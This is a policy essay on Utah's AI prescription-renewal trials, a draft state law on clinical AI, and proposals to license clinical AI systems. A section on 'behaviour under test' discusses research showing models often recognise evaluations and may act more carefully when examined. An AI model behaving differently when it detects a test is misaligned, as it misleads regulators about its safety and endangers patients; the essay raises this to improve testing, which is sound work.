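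The trial's early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

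The slides for the medical board also report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and describe the AI as generally overcautious. Overcaution is the safer error, but a system that sends many routine cases to a physician saves less time. Neither document gives the number of renewals, so readers can't tell how much confidence the results deserve.

Tanner reported on 4 November 2026 that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. Ten months after the announcement, no group of medicines had moved to phase two, either because too few patients had used the service or because the office had withheld its approval. So far, the trial has tested an AI that recommends renewals to a physician, but not one that issues them alone.

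Doctronic probably can't afford to stay in phase one. A physician who spends three minutes on each case can review 20 an hour, which brings in $80 at $4 per case. That is likely to be less than the physician's hourly pay, and Doctronic has other costs. The price makes sense only if physicians eventually review a small share of the cases, so the state should expect the company to press to advance.

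The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, but the FAQ now says the office may grant two. The FAQ also says the trial continues only if the office decides to extend it, but doesn't record a decision. Tanner described the trial as still running in November, so the office presumably extended it.

### Nolla, August and other trials

Utah approved three more health trials in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually let AI provide medicines and care plans without human review. In one, August AI will renew existing prescriptions on much the same terms as Doctronic. In another, Expect Fitness will assess patients and prescribe exercises. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the Expect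 Fitness trial as involving care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Utah had earlier approved a trial of AI for certain dental diagnoses (*Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation*, Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

The third company, Nolla Health, has gone furthest because its AI can start a treatment. It diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels such as tretinoin, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

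The state has set stricter review for Nolla than for the companies that only renew prescriptions:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves prescriptions at first | One physician | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Score needed to advance | None in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusion |
| Final level of review | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

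Nolla's required agreement rate, which would permit 12 disagreements in 250 cases, is lower than Legion's, although diagnosing a rash is harder than renewing a prescription. The lower rate is defensible because the wrong acne cream usually does little harm and because physicians may disagree with each other about a mild rash. With two independent reviewers, the state can measure how often such disagreements occur.

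The ban on missed exclusions is more valuable than the agreement rate. If the AI prescribed tretinoin to a pregnant woman, it would fail the test even if it had agreed with the physicians in every other case. Legion's 98% agreement rate would count a dangerous approval the same as a needless refusal.

Nolla must also report any severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. All prescriptions then go back to full physician review. Utah can therefore narrow the AI's authority without ending the trial, much as a board can restrict a nurse's licence without revoking it.

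### Federal law

A state can suspend only its own rules, so Doctronic's agreement with Utah leaves federal law in force. The FDA regulates some medical software as a device. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal and state law both technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

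Doctronic therefore depends on two regulators that have chosen not to act. Utah has put its promise and the conditions in writing. The FDA could change its position without notice, and that position doesn't include a list of drugs or a schedule of reviews. Morrell and colleagues wanted the FDA to decide how closely a physician should supervise each product, but in Utah the state and the company negotiate that.

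### Utah's draft law on clinical AI

On 24 November 2026 the office published draft legislation called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", which it had written with a state representative, Dave Shallenberger. It is meant for the 2027 session, and the office has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes how it would sort clinical AI into three classes:

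| Class | What the AI does | Needs a regulatory mitigation agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | No |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol | Yes |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Yes |

A directive system works like a nurse with a standing order, except that software decides whether the patient meets the criteria.

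The classes depend on what counts as "meaningful review". Under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five kinds of checking don't qualify:

1. checking only a sample of the outputs;
2. checking an output after it has reached the patient;
3. confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
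4. letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
5. review by a clinician who lacks the time or information to judge the output properly, or who has too many others to check.

On this test, neither of Doctronic's later phases includes meaningful review. In phase two, physicians review each renewal only after the AI has issued it, and in phase three they review only a sample. Doctronic would then still need an agreement. Phase two looks directive because the AI follows a protocol and a physician reviews every case. Phase three is harder to classify because the AI still follows a protocol but physicians don't see most of the renewals.

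Phase one might not qualify either. The physician who approves the metformin renewal sees it before the pharmacy does and can reject it, but may have too little information to tell whether it's dangerous. Similarly, if a hospital's physicians approved an AI system's prescriptions at one every twenty seconds, the system would probably no longer count as assistive, and the hospital would be breaking the law by operating it without an agreement. This gives hospitals a strong reason to limit reviewers' caseloads.

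The fifth item will be the hardest to enforce, because Nonalgorithmic's account mentions no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A regulator could start with the system's logs, which would show how long each reviewer had a case open and how often they changed the result. A very low rate of changes would still be ambiguous, because the AI could be excellent or the reviewers might not be reading the cases.

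The draft would also treat those who control a directive or autonomous system as health care providers, whom patients could sue for malpractice. These parties would include the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without having to work out whether the developer or the clinic had made the mistake.

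A clinician who relied on a wrong output would have a defence if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A jury would often decide whether this was so. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, but fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, but 53% did so when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Clinicians thus have a legal as well as a medical reason to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's.

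Hospitals would have to keep a written record for each AI tool of which version is running, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output and who is responsible if it fails. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence, which the hospital needs to operate. Recording the version would help investigators connect a cluster of errors to a particular update.

The draft would bar any agreement from waiving malpractice liability. It would not change the Division's promise to Doctronic's named prescribers, which concerns professional discipline. A physician could still put their name to thousands of renewals without risking their licence, unless the legislature or the Division also removed that promise.

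## Proposals to license the AI itself

Utah authorises AI prescribing through contracts with individual companies, each lasting a year or two. Several proposals would replace these contracts with a licence, so that an AI system could treat patients on its own authority, as a nurse practitioner does in a full-practice state. They differ on who should hold the licence and how a regulator would decide whether the AI qualifies.

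### Examinations and residencies

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, want to license clinical AI much as states license physicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the steps:

1. The AI passes a national examination for each function it will perform, such as interpreting images.
2. It works under supervision for a time in an accredited health system, which the proposal compares to a physician's residency.
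3. The licence lists the AI's functions, the patients it may treat and its degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, and can switch the AI off if its results fall below a threshold.
5. The AI retakes updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.

The fourth step is modelled on hospital privileges. Discipline would also resemble that for physicians. A board could put the AI on probation, order changes to it, or suspend or revoke its licence. The record of disciplined models would be public, unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank, where patients can't look up physicians. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the system, but would accept having the FDA assess the AI beforehand and state medical boards discipline it.

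Their liability rule is less convincing. It would make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer liable for lower-risk ones that the AI performs more independently. The developer would therefore face the least liability where its errors are most dangerous.

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* that set a pass mark. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its work. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps there but not prescribe alone, and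 would expire after a year or two.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, and its certificates would bind the states. States would stop judging clinical competence but would still set rules on scope of practice and supervision.

Bergman argues for autonomous AI on the grounds that AI that only assists clinicians can't make up for a shortage of them. But assistive AI may relieve more of a shortage than this suggests, because a physician can review many more cases than they could treat, although quick reviews may miss errors.

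### The Cicero Institute's model act

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, would license the company that runs the AI service. The licence would be closer to a pharmacy's than to a nurse's, and its holder could pay fines and buy insurance, which software can't do.

Each licence has a class. Class A covers services that the state regulates as the practice of medicine, without FDA clearance. Class B covers products the FDA has cleared, and Class C covers coaching, monitoring and therapy that involve no diagnosis. The licence also has an autonomy level, which depends on the patient's condition:

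| Condition | AI that advises | AI that acts under supervision | AI that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | L1, if people rely on it in place of their own judgement | L2 | L3 |

At L2 or L3, the AI could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. New companies would normally spend two years on a provisional licence. During that time, the state could limit their locations, patient numbers and functions, or require physicians to review a set number of cases. A full licence would require results at least as good as "human benchmarks".

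Several other provisions favour a wider scope. A general rule restricting what licensed AI may do needs six votes on a nine-member board and written findings of a risk to patients, while a rule widening the scope needs no such majority. Four seats go to clinicians, one to a member of the public and four to people with expertise in areas such as health technology or AI, so these four experts could block a restriction that everyone else supported. The governor could also dismiss any member at will.

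If the state misses its deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 more days. It only has to swear that it meets the insurance and safety requirements. The limits on locations and patient numbers also have a large exception. With a physician's referral and informed consent, the AI may treat patients outside those limits if, for example, they have several chronic conditions or live in an area short of clinicians. Patients with several conditions are often the hardest to treat, and the cap on numbers is meant to limit the harm if the AI treats patients badly.

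The act's two-thirds rule is meant to stop physicians from restricting a competitor, as North Carolina's dentists did with teeth whitening. That worry is reasonable, but a board with few competing clinicians would address it without making restrictions harder to pass than expansions. The rule at least does not apply to the discipline of individual companies, so the head of the licensing agency could still suspend one that gave poor care.

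The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a member's draft for discussion. The two documents are therefore one proposal, and ALEC gives it a second route into state legislatures.

### The Healthy Technology Act

ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a much shorter bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January. The bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it. Utah's trials currently depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene, and the Act would give states like Utah a firmer legal basis.

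The bill doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe or in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review its decisions. Schweikert's 2023 version never left committee.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero and ALEC | Healthy Technology Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Ideally a new federal board | A new federal office | A state licensing agency | The state and the FDA |
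| Who or what receives it | An AI system | An AI model in a particular setting | A company | An AI system |
| Test of competence | An exam for each function, then supervised work | The USMLE, then supervised work | Results during the provisional period | FDA approval |
| Scope and supervision | Set by the licence, narrowed by each hospital | Set by the licence, with state rules on top | Set by class and autonomy level | Left to the state |
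| Who disciplines | A digital board or state medical boards | Mainly the states | The state agency | Left to the state |

### The AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, and titled its article on the new policy *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Taken literally, that position would leave room for a separate, narrower licence, which is how nurse practitioners gained independence. But the AMA says its June 2026 policies treat AI as an assistive tool and not an "autonomous decision-maker", which would rule out an L3 licence under any name.

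Some members wanted explicit legislation. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked the AMA to draft a model law against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Her resolution, which cited Doctronic and the Cicero bill, also proposed a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

The existing AMA policy that Tyroch attached generally calls for a "qualified human" able to override the AI, defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without it. An experienced nurse practitioner running Bergman's rural clinic wouldn't qualify, even in a state that lets her treat patients without a physician. The AMA has in effect extended its older dispute with nurse practitioners to AI policy. But it takes a stronger position on liability than Bressman and colleagues do. It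 holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for the system's failures and carry suitable insurance.

Only the state boards can issue licenses, but the Federation drafts model policies for them and co-owns the USMLE, so Bergman's plan would probably need its cooperation. Its 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, makes physicians responsible for their use of AI and for responding properly to its recommendations. This works when a physician reads an AI's suggestion and prescribes a drug, but it gives a board much less help with an AI that treats patients without a physician.

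### What a high score means for a physician

The sixth premise of the analogy is that tests before authorisation predict conduct after it. There is fairly good evidence of this for physicians. Gray and colleagues (2024) compared newly trained US hospital physicians' scores on the internal medicine board examination with their patients' outcomes. Patients of physicians who scored in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the physicians during residency did not predict patients' outcomes. Some of the researchers work for the board that sets the examination, but it is hard to bias a count of deaths in the examination's favour.

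The examination doesn't cover most of what a physician does in a day. Its scores are informative partly because everyone who takes it has been through a similar medical school and residency. A physician who knows which antibiotic treats pneumonia has almost certainly also learned in that training to notice when a patient is getting worse during a conversation, and to call the laboratory about an impossible result.

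An AI can get a good score on a medical exam partly by recognising familiar answers, which a licensing board would mistake for understanding. Bedi and colleagues (2025) showed this by taking 68 medical questions that language models could be expected to answer and replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". The change would barely hinder a physician who understood the question, but the models' accuracy fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. The drops were smallest in models that reason at length before answering, so current models may do much better.

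Requiring a median score on the USMLE wouldn't exclude many systems either. Language models already do very well on this type of question, and their training data may include some of the questions. The score therefore separates competent physicians from incompetent ones much better than it separates safe AI systems from unsafe ones.

### Behaviour under test

An AI may also recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from evaluations and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If an AI is more careful when it recognises an examination, the examiners will overestimate how careful it is with patients.

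Needham and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. People also change their behaviour when watched, and hospital inspections have continued despite this. Barnett and colleagues (2017) found that 30-day mortality among patients admitted to US hospitals was 7.03% during the weeks of unannounced inspections and 7.21% in the surrounding weeks.

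Examiners can do more about the problem with AI than with physicians. They can mix invented patients into an AI's ordinary caseload every day, with no obvious sign that these cases are tests. They can also run the same case a thousand times with small changes, such as a different age or a misspelt drug name, which no physician would agree to.

### A residency without learning

A physician's residency is both a test and several years of training. The supervised period in the licensing proposals would mostly be a test, because the AI doesn't normally learn from the patients it treats. The developer can use the reviewed cases to improve the model, but the clinicians won't have supervised the new version.

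Updates cause the same problem afterwards. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months and the AI retakes its examinations once a year. Patients use the version that passed for three months, then spend the other nine using versions the examiners haven't tested. A physician's practice also changes over a year, but rarely so abruptly.

Repeating the supervised period for every version would be safer but slow. If the clinic sees 20 suitable patients a day and the licence requires 1,000 reviewed cases, the period lasts 50 working days, or ten weeks. With a new version every 13 weeks, the AI would spend about three-quarters of its time under supervision, and the clinic would get little of the extra capacity it wanted. Pooling cases with similar clinics would shorten the supervised period.

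### The same model with patients and with clinicians

A model's score may also be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

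Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details. In other cases, the model mentioned the right condition but the participant didn't adopt it. Simulations in which another language model played the patient predicted real people's results poorly.

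Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well today's systems would do, but much better evidence about how to test them, because an examination that gives the AI a complete written case skips the step that went wrong.

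Results from real clinics are more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

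The assistant in Nairobi also used GPT-4o. The model did not measurably help members of the public in the UK experiment, but in Kenya it helped clinicians who knew what to write down and could judge a warning. Penda had also worked to get its staff to act on the warnings. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered, but a licence for GPT-4o would have covered both uses.

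Neither study tested an AI that treats patients alone. Bergman points to recent trials in which AI handled much of the thinking involved in primary care. Those trials support testing AI in clinics, but they don't show that a patient who never speaks to a clinician will be safe.

### A model, a version or a deployment

A regulator could license a model, one version of it, or a deployment, meaning a version together with the records and tools it can use, the patients it serves and the people who supervise it.

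Licensing the model is simplest, but the developer can change the model without changing its name. Licensing each version solves that problem but still doesn't account for where the model is used. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning that a vendor's results may not predict how well a model works at a particular hospital. This hospital software predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its vendor had reported good results. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at a Michigan hospital, it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

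Bergman objects to a 2026 White House order that envisages voluntary federal review of the most powerful models before release, because he thinks the risk to patients comes from how an organisation deploys a model. A model that gives excellent advice can still renew metformin for a woman with failing kidneys if nobody has connected it to her blood test results.

The Cicero act licenses the company and relies on monitoring to deal with changes to the model. Companies would have to keep a copy of each version for two years so that the state could replay a decision that harmed someone. But the act exempts parts that the company itself can't access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. In many products that model makes the clinical judgement, so the state couldn't replay the step that went wrong. The Cicero Institute's summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, adds annual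 performance reports and monitoring for gradual changes in the model, but annual reports would be too slow to catch a bad update.

A deployment is the best unit to license because it is what patients encounter, but the number of licences grows quickly. If 300 clinics used a product with four new versions a year, a regulator would face 1,200 applications a year for that product alone. Splitting the work could make this manageable. A national body would test each version once, on knowledge, difficult conversations and patients the AI ought to refuse. Each clinic would then run the new version on a few hundred of its own past cases and have a physician review the answers that changed.

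An AI should need a new licence when it gains permission to order drugs, but not when someone corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions. The AMA already wants insurers to audit their AI review tools after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. A licence could use the same triggers and list the minor changes that the clinic may make without asking.

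### Licensing or device approval

The main alternative is to regulate clinical AI as a medical device, which the FDA already does. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman and colleagues argue that this process suits a product with one maker and one purpose but is harder to apply to general-purpose models. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add tools, leaving it unclear who is responsible. An opinion article excerpted by Penn LDI (2026) calls the process "structurally unfit" for autonomous clinical AI because it was designed for static products.

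In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Clinic staff took the photographs after brief training, so the trial tested the camera, the staff and the software together. This is closer to testing a deployment than a written examination would be. Since 2022, federal law has also let the FDA approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which helps with updates that the manufacturer can foresee.

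A licence doesn't remove the difficulty posed by a model's breadth. The FDA reviews a device for its intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Bressman and colleagues would examine the AI separately for each function on its licence, so somebody would still have to list and test those functions.

Licensing adds control over practice. FDA approval can establish that software detects eye disease accurately, but it can't authorise the software to prescribe under state law, and it can't limit how many cases a supervising physician may review in an hour. Hospitals can set limits to suit their own patients, and a board can restrict one function without restricting the others. The Healthy Technology Act reflects this difference by requiring permission from both the state and the FDA.

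The Cicero act's Class A licence is meant to avoid FDA regulation by defining autonomous AI as a professional service instead of a device. A partial precedent is a March 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use, holding that these were professional services. But laboratory professionals carry out those tests, while an L3 service doesn't require a professional to take part. A state also can't change the federal definition of a device, so the FDA could still regulate a company's AI as a device even if it had a Class A licence.

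It seems better to let the FDA test each version of an AI for its stated uses and leave scope and supervision to states and hospitals. This is close to what Bressman and colleagues would accept if Congress created no new board. The AMA, the main opponent of AI licences, also supports risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

Neither route deals well with errors that nobody reports. The woman with failing kidneys might never connect her illness with a renewal she received months earlier. Permission for an autonomous system should therefore require the deployer to follow up with a sample of its patients, including those who never complain, and to report the results to whoever can withdraw the permission.
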